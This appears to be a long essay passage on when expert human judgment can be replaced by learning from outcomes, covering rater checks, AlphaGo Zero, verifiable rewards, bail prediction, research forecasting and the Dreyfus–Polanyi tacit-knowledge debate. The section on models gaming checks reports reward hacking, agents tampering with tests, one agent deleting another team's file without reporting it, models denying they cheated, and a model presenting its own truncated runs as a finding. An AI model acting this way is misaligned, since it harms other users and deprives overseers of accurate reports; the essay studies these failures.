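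Some cheap checks can show which human ratings to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, to see whether raters rate an item the same way twice. This adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people with no opinion don't have to invent one. Developers who know about a bias can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement, but applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect when a reply endorses a false belief.

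The rater learns nothing from any of these checks about medicine or the model's mistakes. To learn about them, she needs to practice on cases where someone knows the answer. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes similar training for people or systems that watch for manipulation by AI. They would practice on questions with known answers and learn which signs go with an attempt to argue for a wrong answer. Our doctor could likewise grade replies about past patients and find out after each one what the patient turned out to have. The replies would have to come from the latest version of the model, because training on her earlier ratings may have removed the signs of error she had learned to spot.

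## Learning from outcomes instead of experts

A company that has cases with known answers can use them to train its raters. It could also train the model on them directly and do without the raters. That possibility leads to an awkward argument about expert judgment:

- An expert's intuition deserves trust only if she learned it from prompt, clear outcomes.
- Where such outcomes exist, a machine can often learn from them directly.
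- So expert judgment is easiest to replace where it is best, and most needed where it is least reliable.

The first premise comes from Kahneman and Klein. It holds if "outcomes" includes those that other people saw and taught her about. The second premise is less secure, because it depends on whether anyone recorded the outcomes and on what the records measure.

### A Go player without a teacher

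AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. It had first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and trained on no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search produces better move probabilities, *π*, because it has looked at where the moves lead. The program picks its move from these, and when the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small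 technical term, training reduces:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first part corrects the network's forecast of the winner using the game's actual result, which is the only feedback from outside the program. The second part is the behavior cloning formula, except that the network imitates the program's own search instead of an expert. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

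After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human players. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games it had not seen, and it was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero still beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so choosing the network that agreed more with experts would have meant choosing the weaker player.

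Starting from human games did not help much in the long run either. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of human games, because Master also used features that its designers had built by hand.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from trying out moves before playing them. Its network alone was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. The search works because the program knows the rules perfectly, so it can tell exactly what position each move leads to. Silver and colleagues write that their approach suits games in which both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. There are no comparable rules for predicting how a confused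 old man will be on Monday if he stays at home.

### Verifiable rewards in practice

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to a language model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had only learned to predict text and, without having experts show it how to reason, gave it math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a simple program scored them. Training then raised the probability of the answers that scored above the average for that problem.

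Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably, and its initial ability to do so came from text that people wrote.

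With this training alone, the model went from solving 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME to solving 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the final version, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples. It still trained on outcomes where a program could check them, but for other requests it used reward models based on human preferences.

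David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should rely much more on outcomes. They object to what they call human prejudgment, in which a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, our doctor prefers the short reply for the worried son, but she has not seen what he did after reading it. A model trained on her preferences cannot discover better replies that she underrates. Silver and Sutton would reward a system for measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor.

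Someone still has to decide which measurements matter. A tutor can raise exam results by drilling students on past papers, and heart rate is only a small part of what a person wants from health advice. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could state their goals and give feedback, and the system would learn from this which measurements to pursue. People would still use their judgment, but they would apply it to results.

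Mathematics suits this approach best. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whether or not any mathematician finds it convincing. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). People mainly still have to check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

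*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released earlier that autumn, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with checkable answers. OpenAI credits years of work on reinforcement learning, alignment and learning from text, so we can't tell from the score how much the outcome checks contributed.

### Bail decisions and painful knees

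Courts and hospitals also record outcomes, though less completely than a Go program does. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss a court date, rather than to imitate the judges, using each person's age, current charge and prior record.

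In simulations, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court dates.

These figures are hard to calculate because the records show whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released him. Suppose judges release young defendants mainly when their families come to the hearing, and the file doesn't record who came. The young defendants who were released will then mostly return to court. An algorithm trained on these records could predict that young defendants in general are safe to release, including those whom judges jailed because nobody had come for them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

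Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm chooses 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all on record, with the strict judges' 80. The algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges' choices. This method cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail, so the largest gains also depend on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

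Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. But they couldn't check aims that nobody had recorded, such as letting a defendant keep her job.

Outcomes can also reveal something that experts as a group have missed. In the United States, Black patients tend to report more knee pain than white patients even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, or the grade leaves out something within it. A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would leave out the same things. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities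 in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard grade, developed decades ago in white British populations, did not capture. The network did not identify those signs in a form radiologists could use. Its training labels were also human judgments, but they came from the patients, who know their own pain better than a radiologist does. A surgeon would still need other evidence to know whether an operation would help.

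### Five conditions for replacing a judge

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building an algorithm to replace human judgment. The table applies them to Go, to bail, and to deciding how soon the son's father needs care.

| Condition | Go | Bail | The father's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | The board shows everything | The file omits what the judge sees in court | The son's message may omit the decisive fact |
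| A reliable, measurable criterion | Who won | Missed court dates, but only for people released | How ill the father was, if someone follows up |
| A body of similar cases | As many as the program can play | Hundreds of thousands | Many, but scattered across hospitals |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Yes, as research | Probably | Probably, since many people ask chatbots such questions |
| Little risk that change makes the algorithm obsolete | The rules are fixed | Laws and policing change | Illness changes slowly, but treatments and users change faster |

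None of these conditions requires human experts to be good at the task. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms clearly outperform people in two opposite kinds of environment. When validity is very low, people struggle to find the weak cues and use them consistently. When it is very high, people know what to do but occasionally lose concentration, as the driver of an airport shuttle train might.

Their example of a low-validity task is deciding who gets a personal loan. Few borrowers default, so defaults are hard to predict, and loan officers were not especially good at it. Algorithms have largely replaced them, and Kahneman and Klein describe the result as faster, cheaper and fairer. (Lenders have the selective labels problem too, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.)

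Loans are a counterexample to the argument's conclusion. The experts there were unreliable, but lenders could easily replace them because lenders keep records of missed payments. The argument would be more accurate if it dropped the claim about how good the experts are and said only that experts are easiest to replace where someone has recorded enough outcomes. The original conclusion is still partly right, because the feedback that makes an expert good is often recorded. Where nobody records outcomes, experts are hardest to replace, and a company may have to depend on them without being able to find out how good they are.

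### Forecasting research results

Researchers constantly judge which ideas are worth trying, but their feedback is slow, and they rarely find out what would have become of the ideas they rejected. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgments match the results when ideas are carried out. Experts had already rated proposals for research on language models, some written by human researchers and some by an AI agent. Forty-three researchers then each carried out one randomly assigned proposal, spending about 100 hours on average. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the finished projects.

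Before the projects began, the AI's ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas scored 4.8. Afterwards, the AI's ideas fell to 4.1 while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger fall for the AI's ideas probably isn't. Early ratings were mostly only weakly related to later ones, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to end up less exciting than the others.

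The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study is poor evidence about current models' ideas. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who overrated proposals from an unfamiliar source. The later scores were also opinions, but the reviewers could base them on experimental results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, scored predictions against experimental results. They collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of tests. For 45 of the pairs, five specialists in the topic each spent about nine minutes making a prediction. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. A language model that was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers was right 64.4% of the time.

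The model got 29 pairs right and the specialists 22, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Picking the best specialist in each topic after the fact would have given 27. Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The specialists therefore seem to have had little knowledge in common that a majority vote could use.

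On the full set of 1,585 pairs, training on outcomes raised the model's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. The model was about equally accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to recognize the new method, which papers usually report as the winner. It was also right 63.6% of the time about unpublished projects.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings. After training, their model chose the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model without this training. Many of the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so this is a weaker test of forecasting than Wen and colleagues' test.

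In both studies, models did best when they gave only a verdict. The small model's accuracy was 71.35% when it learned to reason before answering. When Wen and colleagues trained their model on its own written reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 48%, probably because the reasoning was poor. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate forecast and one with reasons a researcher can examine.

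These findings support the revised argument. Experts were poor at predicting which method would win, and a model did better once someone had collected the outcomes. But research involves much more than choosing between two finished proposals, and no one has collected outcomes for most of the rest.

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades them as it would an employee, and a score of 100% means it could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented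 these failures as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so it would have been hard to use them as graders.

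Progress was much faster where outcomes were clear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October the best models won more than 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had found it hard to beat. The gap may not last, though. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from its tests because a model usually gets it right the first time. Epoch's staff also set the standard, so the scores measure how far models fall short of that standard, not whether it is the right one.

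### Unrecorded outcomes and costly trials

An expert may have learned from thousands of outcomes that nobody recorded. A fire commander remembers how a floor felt before it gave way, and a nurse remembers the smell of babies who later became ill. Both have valid cues and reasonably good feedback, so their intuitions deserve trust. But a machine cannot learn from the same outcomes, because they exist only in people's memories. The case for buying expert demonstrations and ratings is strongest in fields like these.

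Someone could start recording outcomes now, but collecting enough cases of a rare event could take decades. The records would also help only if they included the cues experts use, such as the babies' smell.

Trial and error can also do harm. AlphaGo Zero lost millions of games to itself without harming anyone, but a medical trial can harm patients. Suppose a hospital wanted to learn whether patients like the father can safely wait until Monday. If 3% of those who wait are seriously harmed, compared with 2% of those treated the same day, a trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. About 38 more people would be seriously harmed in the group that waited. Few hospitals would run such a trial, and doctors are cautious today partly because earlier patients were harmed, though nobody had meant to experiment on them.

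Old records are safer to learn from, but they have the selective labels problem. A simulator lets a machine make mistakes harmlessly, but its designers must already know how the world responds to each action. They largely know how an aircraft responds, but they know much less about how a frightened son would respond.

Outcomes cannot settle some questions. The bail algorithm can estimate how many court dates people will miss if judges release 1,000 more defendants, but not how many missed dates would justify jailing one person who would have come back to court. Experts have no special authority on that question either. A judge's past decisions imply some answer, and a model trained to imitate her would adopt it without anyone having discussed it. Developers who train a model on outcomes at least have to write down what they are trying to achieve.

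### When models game the check

A model can pass an automatic check without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking: the model earns the reward in a way they did not intend. When Mule and colleagues first trained their model to reason, they rewarded it only for correct predictions, and it consistently hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. They had to start the training with examples of good reasoning.

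Under DeepSeek's scoring method, even rare cheating matters in training. Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, and one of its 16 answers passes only because it tampers with the test. The average score is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the cheating answer gets (1 − 0.06)/0.24, or about 3.9. That is more than twice what each honest answer got when 4 out of 16 were right. The reward for cheating is greatest on problems the model can rarely solve honestly.

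In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A check that only measured free space would have counted this as a success.

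GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, lists rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But Gray Swan can count only cheating that its graders recognize, and a low rate in 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

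Cheating was much more common on some security exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on such tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models had an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% when passes by cheating did not count. A developer who had rewarded every pass would have rewarded cheating more than a third of the time. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

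A health chatbot could game an outcome check without tampering with it. Suppose the chatbot's reward depends on whether users say, a week later, that the patient is well. Relatives of patients who died may be less likely to answer, so some of the worst advice would never count against the chatbot. A doctor who read a sample of the conversations might notice what had gone wrong, even if she could not have written a better check in advance.

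Kahneman and Klein likewise want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, to monitor its performance and notice when the environment has changed. They also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to become passive and less alert when an algorithm is in charge. A doctor who has read 500 good replies in a row may well skim the next one. Developers could add replies with known faults to her sample and count how many she catches.

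## The tacit-knowledge objection and the premise that learning removed

A doctor who can see what is wrong with a chatbot's replies, but could not have written a check for it beforehand, knows something that she cannot turn into rules. Critics of AI once took such knowledge as a reason to think that computers would never match experts. Their argument has three steps:

1. Experts know more than they can put into rules.
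2. A computer can do only what people have put into rules for it.
3. So a computer cannot have an expert's skill.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus combined Michael Polanyi's claim about experts with a claim about computers that came from the way programmers worked in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Polanyi's claim about experts

Polanyi's best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from the opening of *The Tacit Dimension*. He had already explained the idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscle movements that she coordinates correctly but can't describe. Similarly, our doctor attends to the sick man and relies on the words "since yesterday". Polanyi thought that nobody can attend to something and rely on it at the same time. If you say "table" twenty times while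 listening to the sound, the word loses its meaning.

He also used faces as an example. British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 features, such as eyes, lips and chins, but a likeness could serve only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

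Polanyi also cited experiments. In one, researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon expected a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not correctly identify them when questioned. Polanyi granted that such studies covered only a small part of what he meant by tacit knowledge.

His claim was about what a skilled person can say. He accepted that someone studying a cyclist's movements might find out how she keeps her balance. He also thought people could pass on skills they couldn't describe. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they learn to recognize a disease only by practicing at the bedside under a teacher. The teacher points to cases, and a student who works out what they have in common has discovered "something we have not been able to tell him."

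### Early AI's dependence on rules

Early AI researchers needed knowledge in explicit form. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes two of them, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who wrote that the only constraint on a computer's user was "that his statements be unambiguous and complete." They noted that someone had to specify what "danger" meant in chess before anyone could program a computer to avoid it. Pattern-recognition programs had a similar limitation, because they mostly depended on a programmer to choose which features to look for.

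The ambition to put all knowledge into rules is much older than computers. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traces it to Plato, who thought a cook working by taste had no real knowledge because he could not state what he did. Leibniz admitted that the most important skills of every trade were unwritten, but he believed someone could write them down because he considered practice just a more complicated kind of theory.

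The claim that computers need such rules described how most people programmed, but it was never a limit on what computers could do. Arthur Samuel had a working checkers program by 1955, and a later version that learned from experience beat a former Connecticut champion. Samuel chose which features of the board the program considered, but the program adjusted how much each one counted.

### Dreyfus and the regress of rules

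In the 1960s, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus concluded that the research was on the wrong track.

One of Dreyfus's main examples was a chess player thinking aloud. The player says he notices that a rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit this. A program can do the second step by trying one move after another. But the player can't have found the rook by checking every possibility, since people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Drawing on Polanyi, Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board had directed the player's attention to the rook without the player examining them one by one.

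At most, this shows that people don't think as those programs did. Dreyfus admitted that a computer might still process the same information in its own way. He therefore needed to explain why written rules would fail even if they didn't have to imitate human thought.

His reason was that rules cannot determine what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored all unusual facts would sometimes miss the decisive one. If a programmer adds the rule "consider allergies if goldenrod grows near the track", the program needs another rule for when to check what grows near the track. Every rule needs a further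 rule for applying it, unless the programmer at some point specifies what matters.

Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, describes how the dispute continued. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wanted to give programs "frames", each a ready-made set of rules for one kind of situation. Dreyfus answered that this would lead to "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts."

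Dreyfus also saw a circularity in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, but that context consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that needed the meanings of the surrounding words before it could determine the meaning of any word could never start.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. This is a fair complaint about the regress argument. Dreyfus had given a good reason to think that rules alone cannot determine when to use rules, but he had not ruled out other ways for a program to determine what is relevant.

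### Five stages of skill

In the 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus proposed that people acquire a skill in five stages, which would also explain why experts are bad at supplying rules. The table applies the stages to chess, largely following *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992).

| Stage | How the player chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Novice | Applies strict rules, for example about the value of the pieces |
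| Advanced beginner | Also notices things that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and concentrates on what matters for it |
| Proficient | Sees at once what the position calls for, such as an attack on the king, then works out how to do it |
| Expert | Sees the right move immediately |

In this account, a novice starts with rules that an expert no longer uses. An expert who goes back to them performs haltingly. When an engineer asked a specialist for her rules, she may therefore have given the ones she learned as a student, which would help explain why interviews for expert systems often went badly.

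The brothers based the stages largely on what it is like to have a skill. That is weak support for their claim that experts use no rules at all, because a person can follow a rule without being aware of it. But the argument against AI depends only on the weaker claim that experts cannot fully state what they know.

### Autor's version

In a 2014 paper on what he called Polanyi's paradox, the economist David Autor used the same two claims to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers could write down procedures for bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work, so computers and machines replaced many people in these mostly middle-income jobs. Nobody could write down how to persuade a jury or tidy an unfamiliar room. Employment therefore grew among highly paid professionals and low-paid service workers, while it fell in middle-income jobs.

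Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, interprets Autor as saying that machines would never completely replace people's tacit knowledge, and calls his conclusions premature. But Autor's paper was more careful. It described machine learning as an attempt to overcome the paradox by inferring, from examples, the rules that people apply without knowing them, though Autor still thought the remaining obstacles were immense.

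He has since changed his view. In a 2024 essay on AI and middle-class jobs, he wrote that earlier computers were excellent at routine procedures and poor at work that requires tacit knowledge, and that AI's strengths are the reverse. He suggested that AI could help people with less training do some of the work now reserved for doctors and lawyers.

### A learning procedure instead of a theory

When a program learns from examples, the programmer still writes instructions, but they describe how to learn and not how to do the task. Suppose a developer has a collection of messages about confused patients, each with our doctor's verdict that the patient needs care today or can wait. A very simple learning program gives every phrase a weight, adds up the weights of the phrases in a message to get a sum *s*, and calculates the probability that she would say "today":

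*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

All the weights start at zero. After each message, the program adds 0.1 × (*y* − *p*) to the weight of every phrase in it, where *y* is 1 if the doctor said "today" and 0 if she said the patient could wait.

The first message contains "since yesterday" and "no fever", and the doctor said "today". Their weights sum to zero, so *p* is 0.5, and each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second message contains "for the past year" and "no fever", and she said the patient could wait. The weights now sum to 0.05, so *p* is 0.51, and each weight falls by about 0.05. "Since yesterday" now has a weight of 0.05, "for the past year" has −0.05, and "no fever" is back to about zero.

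After two messages, the program has begun to treat sudden confusion as urgent and the lack of a fever as uninformative. The doctor never stated either rule, and the developer may not know any medicine. The formula for changing the weights isn't specific to medicine, so the same program could learn to sort legal complaints.

This program can only add up phrases, and someone had to decide that phrases were what to count. A neural network applies the same kind of correction to many layers of weights. With enough examples, its early layers learn to detect useful features in raw text or images, so programmers no longer have to supply those features as they did in the 1960s.

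Training of this kind resembles Polanyi's description of teaching. In both, the teacher points to cases and the learner finds what they have in common, so the teacher doesn't have to say what she sees. Polanyi thought the student needed intelligence to do this, whereas a learning program does it by adjusting weights.

Learning from examples also avoids the regress. Dreyfus thought a programmer would eventually have to say what was relevant. In a trained network, the examples have already determined how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and the network needs no further rule for when to apply its weights. A language model also avoids the circle of word meanings. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list layer by layer according to the context, so no word needs a settled meaning at the start.

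In 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that programmers now needed only an algorithm that lets a computer acquire a skill "without having to have a theory of it." They saw no obvious theoretical reason why neural networks could not succeed at chess, although they thought the practical problems were immense. By then, their main objection was that networks might not generalize from examples as people do.

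### Whether a trained network still follows rules

A defender of the original argument could reply that a trained network is itself a set of rules. A computer runs it by exact arithmetic, and a person with enough time and paper could do every step by hand. The computer is therefore still only following formal instructions.

The objection uses "rules" in two senses. Polanyi meant rules that an expert could state, and no doctor could state a network's arithmetic or would recognize it as her reasons. The claim that computers follow rules is correct if "rules" includes every exact computation. But then a critic has to show that no exact computation could reproduce an expert's skill, and experts' inability to explain themselves does not show this.

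Dreyfus himself drew much of this distinction in 1972. He described how a cyclist keeps her balance by riding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. At twice the speed, the curves need to be only a quarter as sharp. The formula describes her riding, but she does not use it, just as planets do not solve equations to stay in orbit.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had made a related distinction in 1950 between rules of conduct, which are rules for what a person should do, and laws of behavior, which describe what a person does. He was willing to grant that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct, but he saw no reason to think that laws of behavior did not exist. Dreyfus replied that behavior can be orderly without following laws that a program could use.

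Dreyfus allowed that a computer might in principle reproduce a person's behavior by solving the physical equations for the nervous system, although he suspected that the calculation was too large for any possible computer. He also thought this would not vindicate AI researchers, who wanted programs to work with facts about the task rather than facts about neurons. A trained network fits neither description, because it works with the son's message rather than the chemistry of the doctor's brain, and nobody has written down how a doctor should read the message. Where such networks do a task well, they are evidence for Turing's side of the dispute.

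In an early example, published two years before Dreyfus's book, Goldberg used very simple models to reproduce much of clinicians' judgment without asking the clinicians for any rules. A clinician could have read the 11 weights in the model of her judgment and said whether they seemed right. But a large network can have billions of weights, and a doctor would learn nothing from reading them about how she judges.

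### Predictions that failed

In 1965, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how well digital computers could handle them. He called some "totally intractable", including solving riddles, translating natural languages and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. He thought computers could manage chess, Go and difficult mathematical proofs only to a small extent.

He was right that the optimists of his time were badly mistaken. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. By 1965, as Crease recounts, Simon also expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985.

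But Dreyfus's own predictions failed too. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Scott Aaronson recounts. *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a 2024 paper by Schuering and Schmid, credits deep learning with solving image and text tasks at a human level. Dreyfus had also expected that machines able to handle language and varied patterns would have to be entirely different from digital computers, with the brain as their only model, but today's networks run on digital chips.

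Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second and judged them largely by criteria that people had written. Its victory shows only that a computer can sometimes match an expert's results without acquiring the expert's tacit knowledge. Translation and image recognition are better evidence against the claim that computers need stated rules, because programs became good at them by learning from examples after people had spent decades trying to write the rules.

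Schuering and Schmid nevertheless conclude that AI has not fully disproved Dreyfus. They argue that a self-driving car that swerves into a pole to spare a person only appears to reason ethically. Their examples, which include the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, are poor evidence about current models. Their conclusion also depends on whether a system really understands what it is doing. The three-step argument was about a separate question, and its conclusion was that a system cannot do what an expert does.

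### Where experts' silence still matters

Polanyi's claim about experts still holds. A doctor whose judgments were used to train a network can't explain them any better than before, and the network's developers usually can't explain them either.

Some tacit knowledge also belongs to a group. Piore describes how factories install new equipment. The engineers who designed it run it first, then gradually hand it over to operators, who come to understand it differently and often modify it. The operators have great trouble putting what they do into words. Piore objects to dividing such work into separate tasks and asking which ones a machine could do, because part of the skill lies in how the tasks fit together. A company that bought separate demonstrations of each task might therefore miss that part of the skill, even if every demonstration was excellent.

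The old objection also applies to rubrics, in a weaker form, because developers who use them again depend on what experts can state. Unlike an expert system, a language model that grades replies by a rubric has learned from other text to recognize different ways of saying the same thing. If the rubric awards points for telling the son to seek help today, the doctor does not have to add rules for every phrasing. Aristotle made a similar point against Plato when he wrote that applying general rules about blame to a particular case still takes perception. The model can supply some of that perception for the criteria the doctor wrote down, but it has much less to go on for a criterion she never thought to mention.

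## What deep learning left unanswered

A program can learn from a doctor's verdicts without anyone writing down her rules, so the old argument that computers cannot have an expert's skill fails. Did deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, answer the objection or only get around it? That depends on which of three questions the objection was meant to raise:

1. Can a machine acquire a skill that nobody can state?
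2. Does the machine then handle new cases as a skilled person would?
3. Does anybody understand the skill better afterwards?

Neural networks have learned to play Go, translate and recognize images, so machines can acquire at least some skills that people haven't put into words. It is much less clear whether the networks generalize as people do, or whether people learn anything from the networks' success. Many disputes about AI and tacit knowledge continue because the two sides are answering different questions among these.

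### What a network has acquired

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Her argument concerns whether a machine that learns something no programmer wrote down has acquired knowledge or only the ability to produce the right outputs.

Davies wanted a category between explicit knowledge, such as a rule stored in a database, and mere conformity to a rule. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but also to the rule "slit pupils mean cat" if the two features always occur together. Its answers alone don't show which feature it uses. For tacit knowledge, Davies required three things:

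- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs about the same fact share an internal cause. A single mechanism should produce "Paris" whether someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is or which city to visit to see it. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would not qualify.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs about the same fact have a common property that sends them to that mechanism.

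Davies thought networks lacked the required syntactic structure because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding answers that the representations need only be close to each other, and that language models place words with similar meanings close together.

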